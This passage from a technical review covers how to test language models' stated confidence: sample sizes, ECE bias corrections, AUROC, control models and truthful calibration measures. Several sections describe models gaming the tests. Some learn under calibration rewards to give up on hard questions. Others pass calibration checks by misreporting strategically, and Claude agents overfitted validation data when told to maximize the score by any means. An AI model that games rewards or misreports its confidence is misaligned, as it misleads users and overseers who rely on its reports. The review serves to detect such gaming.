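The 660 answers cover one level of confidence. A developer who checks ten levels needs ten such groups, and a perfectly calibrated model will then fail at least one check about 40% of the time. Testing each group at 0.5% significance reduces this to about 5%, but increases the number of answers needed per group from 660 to about 1,120.

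Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to detect a gap between stated confidence and accuracy must grow with the inverse square of the gap, unless the stated confidence is close to 0 or 100%. Their bound, which doesn't rely on a normal approximation, shows that about 2,400 answers are enough for a five-point gap. Stated confidence of 100% is much easier to test, because a single wrong answer disproves it. If a model states 100% and is right 95% of the time, there is an 80% chance that 32 answers will include an error.

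Repeated responses to the same question add less information than responses to new questions. Wang and colleagues, who developed CalibSFT, sampled 32 responses to each AIME question, so one 30-question competition gives 960 responses. If the correctness of two responses to the same question has a correlation of 0.5, those 960 responses provide only about as much information as 58 independent ones. A simple remedy is to resample whole questions when calculating the margin of error. Ye and colleagues did this with 797 forecasts about 230 events, resampling events instead of forecasts.

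### The bias in ECE

ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so chance errors in opposite directions can't cancel. As *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, even a perfectly calibrated model will therefore have an ECE above zero in a finite sample. With 198 answers, the size of GPQA Diamond, spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07. If it stated 70% for every answer and was right 70% of the time, all the answers would fall in one bin and the average would be about 0.03. Comparing models by ECE on a small test set favours those that use fewer levels of confidence.

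The correction is simplest for the squared gap. On average, chance adds the variance of the bin's accuracy to it, so we can subtract an estimate of that variance:

$$(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}$$

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 74 right. The squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0019, so the corrected estimate is slightly below zero and gives no sign of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

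Ordinary ECE has no such exact correction. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* treats each bin's accuracy as a normal variable centred on the observed value, simulates it many times, and subtracts the average amount by which the simulated ECE exceeds the observed one. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) computes the same correction faster, using an integral instead of simulation.

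Binning also makes ECE too low when overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE can be too high or too low, and that using more bins doesn't always help. Verbalized confidence often avoids this cancellation, because models mostly state a few round numbers and each number can have its own bin.

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, multiply each answer's error $z-c$ by the next answer's error, and average the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points at every confidence level, they average about 0.01. The expected result never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

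They also turn it into a test that is valid at any sample size but conservative. With 1,000 answers near 70% confidence, the average product must exceed about 0.028, which requires a gap of roughly 17 points between confidence and accuracy on every answer. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy on the same 1,000 answers would easily detect a five-point gap, but it would miss overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

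### Recalibrating on one half and scoring on the other

Błasiok and colleagues showed that a model is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its confidence would lower a proper loss. A developer can therefore test calibration by fitting a recalibration map, which might replace 90% with 75%, on half of the held-out answers. If the map lowers the Brier score on the other half, the confidence was probably miscalibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) defines calibration error as the loss that the best possible map would remove, and calls the remaining loss refinement error.

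Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, extend the method to the absolute gap that ECE measures. Let $s_i$ be +1 if the map raises the confidence of answer $i$, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it alone. The estimate on the second half is

$$\frac1n\sum_i s_i\,(z_i-c_i)$$

Suppose a calibrated model's confidence is 70% but, by chance, only 66% of its answers in the first half are correct. The map will lower its confidence, but the average accuracy in the second half is still 70%, so the estimate averages zero. Ordinary ECE on the first half would be 0.04.

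When the model is miscalibrated, the estimate tends to be too low, because a map that moves confidence in the wrong direction subtracts from it. If answers at 70% confidence are right 60% of the time and each half contains 50 of them, the estimate averages about 0.085 instead of 0.10. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, while a result near zero may only mean there was too little data to fit the map. Berta and colleagues use several splits so that every answer gets scored. The terms where the map lowers confidence add up to the overconfident part of the error, and the other terms add up to the underconfident part.

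They tested 17 estimators on tasks built from real classifiers, where they knew the true calibration error, and theirs was among the most accurate. They haven't tested it on language models trained to state confidence, but the method doesn't depend on how the confidence was produced. Its only input from the model is the stated confidence, so the model that always states 80% would pass on maths, where it is right 83% of the time.

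### AUROC and the split Brier score

AUROC reveals the breakdown in that model, since its value on maths was 0.51, close to the chance level of 0.5. Splitting the Brier score into its components also reveals it, because the discrimination term is zero when every answer gets the same confidence. Reporting the irreducible term also shows how much of an improvement in the Brier score came from higher accuracy.

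During training, the warning sign is ECE falling while AUROC stays flat, as in the RLCR runs by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also counted how many different confidence values the model gave across several responses to one question, and this count stayed low throughout training. The count needs no labels, so it is easy to track, but it is only a hint. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found over 99% of its responses to the AMC 2024 maths competition in either the lowest or the highest confidence bin. Its AUROC there was still 0.85, so crude confidence values can still be informative.

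AUROC has the opposite problem when a test set mixes easy and hard questions. In the first worked example, the model that stated 90% or 50% had an AUROC of 0.74. But if those two levels only mark easy and hard questions, the stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty. Reporting AUROC separately for each level of difficulty would show this. A developer can also sample many answers to each question and compare the stated confidence with the fraction that are correct. Lovén and colleagues did something close to this with their 100 tasks.

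AUROC is noisy on small test sets too. With 140 right and 60 wrong answers, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07.

### Accuracy and refusals against a control model

To detect confidence reward hacking, a developer needs a control model with the same starting point, data and number of training steps, but rewarded only for correctness. The developer then sorts the questions by difficulty, using a measure the trained model can't influence, such as whether the prompt contains the facts needed for the answer. If the calibrated model is less accurate than the control mainly on hard questions, and answers "Unknown" to them more often, it has probably learned to give up on them.

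Tan and colleagues used this test to show selective hacking, but their results also show how easily the test can miss it. The log score at weight 1 and the Brier score at weight 2 both did clear damage on their modified HotpotQA. When they trained and tested models on ordinary HotpotQA, where the necessary paragraphs are always present, the same two rewards gave 64.7% and 65.1% accuracy, against 65.7% for the control. A developer who had used only the ordinary questions would have concluded that both rewards were safe.

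The control model must also answer in the same format as the models it is compared with. Ni and colleagues report that RLCR and DCPO, which rewards answer and confidence separately, ended 9.9 and 5.0 points below correctness-only training in accuracy on five maths sets. But the correctness-only model didn't have to state its confidence. When they asked it to, its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 60.2%, which reduces the gaps to 6.3 and 1.4 points. Ma and colleagues' results show a similar reduction.

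Even a fair comparison doesn't identify the cause of a loss of accuracy. RLCR's reward never favours giving up, yet accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition was 63.5% after RLCR and 74.0% for the control when it stated its confidence. On MATH-500 the two were almost equal. Ni and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between the two goals within one set of parameters, but unstable training or responses that hit a length limit could produce much the same result. Refusals would point to reward hacking, so it helps to count them separately from wrong answers.

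### Does confidence follow accuracy across benchmarks?

If a model is calibrated on every benchmark, its mean confidence equals its accuracy on each one, so when accuracy falls from one benchmark to another, mean confidence falls by the same amount. Between the two maths sets that Wang and colleagues compared, RLCR's mean confidence fell only a quarter as far as its accuracy.

They also report the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy across eight maths sets, which rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when CalibSFT came before RLCR. But correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and it can be high even if the line is almost flat. The slopes below are calculated from the accuracies and mean confidences that Ni and colleagues publish for five maths sets and five sets of factual questions. The training used only maths.

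| Training | Test questions | Mean accuracy | Mean confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Maths | 60% | 97% | 0.07 |
| RLCR | Maths | 54% | 60% | 1.06 |
| DCPO | Maths | 59% | 70% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | Factual | 31% | 91% | 0.37 |
| RLCR | Factual | 31% | 62% | 1.12 |
| DCPO | Factual | 32% | 78% | 0.74 |

On maths, the correctness-only model has a correlation of 0.90 and a slope of only 0.07. Its confidence rises with accuracy, but too little to be useful as a warning about hard problems.

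RLCR's slope on the factual questions looks excellent even though the model is overconfident by 31 points on average. An error of the same size at every confidence level doesn't change the slope, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy should be reported with it. RLCR's slope of 1.06 on maths is very different from the 0.25 in the other experiment, which used the same starting model and training questions. With so few benchmarks, the results depend heavily on which ones are chosen.

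*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how unstable such lines can be. It measures a different quantity, how closely a model's worded confidence follows its token probabilities, and plots it against accuracy on eight tasks. The slope was 0.36 with all eight tasks and 1.07 when one was left out. Varying the difficulty within a single task avoids some of this noise. Michael and colleagues did this by allowing four different margins of error in guesses about a person's age at death.

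### Plotting labelled accuracy against the reward

When the reward contains no information about correctness, the most useful chart plots the reward alongside accuracy on a small labelled set at regular points during training. In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, a developer who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well. Their control run, trained on true labels, is also important because ordinary overtraining can lower accuracy too.

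They also tracked label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is right, and reward accuracy, the share of responses whose reward matches the one that true labels would give. Suppose eight responses to a hard question are all wrong, two of them agree, and the other six each give a different answer. The vote wrongly rewards the two that agree and correctly gives nothing to the other six, so reward accuracy is 75% even though the majority answer is wrong. Label accuracy is therefore the clearer warning sign when a model starts out weak.

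A few hundred labelled questions are enough to notice a collapse, which is much less work than labelling the whole training set. But accuracy alone doesn't reveal damage such as that caused by GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For a calibration reward, the chart should include the Brier score on held-out questions and, if possible, a second run without the division.

### Domains and events that training never saw

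Keeping whole domains out of training is the most direct test of whether calibration transfers. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, training on maths with RLCR gave an expected calibration error of 0.105 on maths but 0.354 on factual questions. With DCPO, the error was 0.139 on maths and 0.483 on factual questions.

Part of such a rise comes from the questions themselves, which are harder for the model. The results of Wang and colleagues make this visible because they include a correctness-only control:

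| Training on maths | ECE on eight maths sets | ECE on eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |

RLCR's ECE more than doubled outside maths, but the control's rose by more in absolute terms. RLCR's ECE was 54% lower than the control's on maths and 39% lower on the other sets, so most of what it had learned carried over.

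A domain is no longer a held-out test once a developer uses it to choose between methods or checkpoints. Finlay and colleagues avoided this by using only maths to choose their checkpoints. Ideally, some test domains should differ from the training data only in subject and others only in difficulty, because harder questions damaged calibration much more than new subjects did in the medical experiments.

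Later events provide a test that nobody can have seen in advance. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, with forecast dates that began just after the model's release and ended in February 2026. They chose settings using separate events from January and February 2026, then tested on events from March to May. The model could search only for articles available on the date of each forecast. Their best version lowered the model's Brier score, summed over all possible outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

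A model can score badly on later events because it found too little evidence, even if it reported its uncertainty well. To separate searching from forecasting, Ye and colleagues had one model make forecasts from evidence that another had collected. They found that training had improved both. Without such a swap, a developer could mistake better searching for better calibration.

### Checking just above an approval threshold

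If a model overstates its confidence to win approval, its stated confidence should cluster at the threshold. In the earlier example, the answers at exactly 80% confidence were right only 70% of the time. By the formula above, about 125 of these answers would be enough to detect this 10-point gap.

The cluster is weak evidence, because models tend to output round numbers and may give 80% whatever the threshold. A better test would train two copies with different thresholds, such as 75% and 85%, and check whether the cluster moves. This test is only a proposal so far, and it would miss a model that overstates its confidence by varying amounts when approval depends smoothly on confidence.

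### A second signal that was never rewarded

If training changes only the confidence a model states, another measure of its confidence may stay calibrated. The developer can compare the two measures on the same answers before and after training. If the difference between them grows, that is a reason to label some answers as correct or incorrect and find out which measure has become less calibrated.

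Agreement between sampled answers is the easiest choice. Ni and colleagues measured it with ten responses per question on their correctness-only model:

| Confidence signal | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Factual ECE | Factual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness only | 0.339 | 0.723 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Stated, DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
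| Sample agreement | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Companion model | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

Agreement had the best AUROC on both kinds of question, so it is a useful check on how a model ranks its answers. But it was badly overconfident on factual questions, and it is not a useful check on majority-vote training because agreement is the reward there.

Two signals can also agree because they share a mistake. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found a close match between worded confidence and token probabilities on Ruin Names, a task about humorous edits of names, although accuracy was fairly low. The paper suggests that both signals may have tracked how familiar a name looked. Agreement between signals is therefore not evidence of calibration without some labelled answers.

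The companion in the last row is CoCal, Ni and colleagues' method. It is a small four-layer network that takes as input the main model's final-layer activations, both at the last token and averaged over the response. It is trained with squared error on the responses produced during correctness-only training, each labeled right or wrong. The main model's reward doesn't depend on the companion's number, so training doesn't push the main model to change that number. The companion takes about 0.2 milliseconds per response, while sampling ten answers takes over three seconds.

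The 0.104 makes the factual results look slightly better than they should, because it comes from a version whose target was the question's success rate for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. If the companion can't distinguish right from wrong responses on questions with a 70% success rate, its best output is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% rather than 70%. This bias toward low confidence helps on hard factual questions whether or not the companion has detected that they are hard. The other three figures come from a version trained on plain right-or-wrong targets, which don't create this bias, so its AUROC of 0.726 is better evidence of transfer.

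To audit models trained with calibration rewards, a companion has to work on a model other than the one it learned from. Ni and colleagues took companions from the correctness-only run and applied them to the DCPO and RLCR models after the same number of steps. On the DCPO models, this improved both ECE and AUROC at all three stages of training they tested. On the RLCR model, it improved both at step 40, but results were less consistent later in training. By contrast, moving a companion between stages of the correctness-only run worked well in all six combinations, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 and an ECE of 0.09 to 0.12.

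They suggest that RLCR models are harder because they write an analysis of their own confidence, which changes the activations that the companion reads. If so, a disagreement between the companion and a late RLCR model could mean that the companion has failed and the stated confidence is fine. Training a new companion on labelled answers from the RLCR model should reduce this problem. The method requires access to the model's activations, which most outside auditors don't have.

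## How a calibration test can be passed without knowledge

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to show that both can be perfectly calibrated, although the Brier score is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The second forecaster knows how often it rains, but a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing that.

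### Calibrated whatever the weather

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can predict each forecast and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster can randomize, and the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the forecast, the forecaster can make the calibration error as close to zero as they like.

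A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test by keeping a record of past errors and using it to randomize the next forecast. Suppose it has rained on 6 more of the "60%" days than those forecasts implied, and on 3 fewer of the "70%" days. The forecaster now announces 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. If it rains, the error at 60% grows and the error at 70% shrinks. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. Because 1/3 × 6 equals 2/3 × 3, the effects on the total squared error nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The forecaster can always find either two neighbouring levels like these or a level with no error, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and a forecast of 100% can never be too low.

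*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated against an opponent who chooses the weather, without knowing the opponent's strategy. A forecaster who did know the strategy could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest of 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. Rounding adds at most 5 points of error, and over 1,000 days chance adds at most another 5 on average. So for every strategy of the opponent, some reply keeps the expected calibration error within 10 points. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy does this against every opponent. In general, $N^3$ days are enough for an expected error of at most $1/N$. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

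### Other tests have the same weakness

It is hard to design a test that exposes an ignorant forecaster, as Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) explain in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*. Many standard tests are prequential, which means they use only the forecasts the expert actually made and the outcomes that followed. In 2003 Sandroni proved that if a finite test of this kind is likely to pass an expert who knows the true process, whatever that process is, an ignorant expert can pass it with almost the same probability. The proof uses the minimax argument again. Since an expert who knew the process could pass by reporting it, some random mixture of made-up theories passes whatever the process is.

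The theorem covers only tests that an informed expert is likely to pass whatever process generates the events. The theorem doesn't cover a test that requires an AUROC of 0.7, because that test rejects some honest experts when the events are unpredictable. For example, an expert who correctly gives 50% for each fair coin flip would fail it.

Testers can also avoid the theorem by assuming something about the process. If both sides know that the data are independent flips of one coin with an unknown bias, the tester can ask the expert to state the bias in advance and compare it with the long-run frequency. Sandroni and Shmaya study a broader class, exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. They construct a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing, but it needs an infinite sequence of outcomes. With finite data, the ignorant expert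 can still pass any prequential test that informed experts are likely to pass. Infinite data doesn't help a tester who assumes nothing about the process.

The other way to keep an ignorant expert from passing is to require more than forecasts along the path that occurred. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test in which the expert submits a complete theory at the start, including forecasts for histories that never happen. An expert who announces the true process passes with probability one, while every method of choosing theories at random fails on some sequences of outcomes. Those sequences form a large set in a topological sense, but they need not be likely. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant expert can still choose theories at random so that rejection is unlikely under all of them. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that experts' ability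 to acquire information can help distinguish them from charlatans.

### A fixed set of questions

Unlike Foster and Vohra's forecaster, a language model answering a fixed held-out set normally gets no feedback on one answer before giving the next, so it can't use later answers to offset earlier calibration errors. A coding agent that receives test results as it works, and retains them, would be closer to the forecaster's situation.

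A model can pass a calibration test on a fixed collection of questions by reporting its average success rate on each dataset. Suppose a test has three datasets of equal size, and a model answers 90%, 60% and 30% of their questions correctly. If it recognizes each dataset from the format and always states that dataset's percentage, its ECE is zero on each one, apart from chance variation. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.78 when we pool them, so the pooled result also makes its confidence look informative about individual questions.

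A confidence score that varies by question can also pass without assessing the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates a score based only on each question's difficulty. With difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score has perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83, but it assigns equal confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. A user can still use it to see which questions are more likely to be answered wrongly.

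Real confidence signals can also have similar ECEs but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for verbalized confidence, 0.043 for a signal based on the model's behaviour and 0.037 for one read from inside the model, and the differences were within chance. But the discrimination term of the Brier score was more than twice as large for the behavioural signal as for verbalized confidence. The three ECEs come from different sets of questions, so the comparison between them is imperfect.

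### Good calibration from shortcuts

A model that recognizes a dataset by its format is using a shortcut, a superficial cue that happens to predict the outcome. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for shortcuts in five older and much smaller language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, after fine-tuning them on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. These are the ranges across the five models for three of the tasks:

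| Task | Predictions relying on shortcuts | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 92–97% | 0.01 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 |
| Grammatical acceptability (COLA) | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 |

On AG News, almost all predictions relied on shortcuts and calibration was nearly perfect. In one error, a model labelled a world news story about US relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business. A model like this could lose both accuracy and calibration on news where words no longer go with their usual topics.

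Bihani and Rayz's results show that a model can have low ECE while relying heavily on shortcuts. Their further conclusion, that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, seems too strong. The hate-speech models relied on shortcuts about as much as the AG News models but were badly calibrated. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, BERT had both the highest share of shortcuts (97%) and the highest ECE (0.39). The paper's definition of a shortcut also includes sensible cues, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The study measured classifiers' label probabilities, so it's only indirect evidence about models trained to state their confidence.

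### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster can get a good calibration score without knowing the truth, and one who does know it can improve their score by hiding some of it. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if honest forecasts get the lowest expected error, at least approximately. They found that the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful in sequential forecasting.

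Their example repeats a round of three events. The first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows all this and sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

| Event | Honest forecast | Strategic forecast after heads | Strategic forecast after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The coin lands heads | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2. Never happens | 0% | 50% | 0% |
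| 3. Always happens | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The strategic forecaster makes exactly two forecasts of 50% per round, and exactly one of those events happens, so its ECE is zero. The honest forecaster's ECE depends on the coin flips. After 100 rounds the number of heads will usually differ a little from 50, which gives an average ECE of about 0.013. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the honest forecaster ahead, with 0.083 against 0.167 for the strategic one.

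The Brier score is truthful because it is proper, but the randomness of coin flips keeps it above zero even when forecasts give their true probabilities. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a truthful measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasts. Their proposal, the subsampled smooth calibration error, selects each event with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the selected events, and averages over all possible selections.

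In the example, the strategic forecaster's two errors cancel only if the selection includes both events or neither. Half the time it includes just one, leaving an error of one half. The honest forecaster's single error on the coin also counts half the time. The two forecasters therefore have the same expected error under the new measure, over any number of rounds, so the strategic one doesn't lower its expected error by giving up accuracy.

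Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest forecasting always scores within a constant factor of the best possible. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, show that no measure can make honesty exactly optimal if it also reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in large samples, because misreporting can score better after rare runs of outcomes. If twenty fair coins all land tails and twenty certain events follow, a forecaster who keeps saying 50% looks calibrated, while one who honestly switches to 100% doesn't. The chance of such a run is about one in a million, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which a forecaster can gain extremely little by misreporting.

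*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a calibration measure can be perfectly truthful on a fixed test set, and that existing measures do badly there. Replacing all of a model's confidences with their average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes. With binned ECE, this is because a constant confidence puts every answer in one bin, where all the errors can cancel.

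Their alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error. It splits the answers at a random boundary $q$ between 0 and 1, adds up confidence minus outcome on each side and squares the two sums:

$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{c_i<q}(c_i-z_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{c_i\ge q}(c_i-z_i)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

The expected value of each squared sum is the group's squared bias plus the variance of its outcomes. The variances add up to the same total wherever the boundary between groups falls, so the report can change only the bias, and honest confidence makes the bias zero. Ordinary squared ECE divides by the number of answers in each bin, so the variance total also depends on the report, which determines which answers fall in each bin.

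Suppose a test draws 100 questions at random from a pool in which a model has a 90% chance of answering half the questions correctly and a 50% chance on the other half. An honest model, which states 90% or 50% accordingly, has an average ECE of about 0.045. A model that always states 70% averages about 0.037. Lower is better, so the less informative model scores better on ECE. The honest model scores better on the new measure, with an average of 0.0017 compared with 0.0021 for the constant model.

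Both of those figures approach zero as the test set grows, because both models are calibrated. A truthful measure removes the reward for hiding information, but a low value still isn't evidence that the model has any. The measure also wouldn't be a safe training reward by itself, because it gives a perfect score to a model that fails every question with 0% confidence, as the Brier term alone does.

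### When the held-out set becomes a target

Even a good measure loses its value if developers keep using the same questions to make decisions. Suppose a developer has 50 checkpoints that all state 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and tests each on the same 200 questions. Each has a true Brier score of 0.21, but if the measurement errors were independent, the best would score about 0.18 by luck. The real effect is usually smaller because checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right. The same selection occurs when a developer tries several rewards, or several weights on the Brier term, and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, which makes the held-out set part of training even though no gradient comes from it.

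In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 random attributes and random labels, then kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both the training set and the held-out set. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes was over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

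Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that sits between the developer and the held-out data. The developer asks for the average of some quantity, such as the squared error of the stated confidence, and the algorithm compares the training average with the held-out average. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-out questions. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

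If Thresholdout's threshold is 0.04 and a model has a Brier score of 0.12 in training and 0.13 on the held-out set, the developer would normally see 0.12. If the held-out score were 0.20, the developer would see roughly 0.20 and use up one of a limited number of such answers. The number of questions a developer can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result, although Dwork and colleagues used a looser setting than their proof requires.

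The method works better for ordinary held-out questions than for held-out domains. If a model trained on maths is tested on law, the two averages will probably differ every time, which would soon use up the budget. The theorem allows the first estimate to come from any source, so a developer could compute it from a separate sample of law questions instead of the training set.

It is less clear how much protection developers need in practice. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and found that choosing settings on the test set inflated accuracy, but often by less than other sources of noise. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned this way. The researchers tried only 30 settings per run, and they measured accuracy, so calibration might behave differently.

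AI agents can search much harder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. The agents overfitted little under neutral instructions. When they had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score by any means, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

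Bertran and colleagues also tested a simpler safeguard, in which the agent learns only whether a new model beats the best one so far. The agents did at least as well as they did with full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the final measured loss is within 4.7 percentage points of the true loss with 95% confidence. But many of the methods that developers would want to compare differ in Brier score by less than 0.047.

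This kind of protection weakens when there are several ways to be the best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of existing models. When the leaderboard showed only new records on the overall score, the attacker's final entry falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. When it also showed the separate task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the rate rose to 95%. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem. But calibration studies typically report accuracy, ECE and AUROC on several datasets, which gives a developer many chances to find a model that looks best on at least one score.
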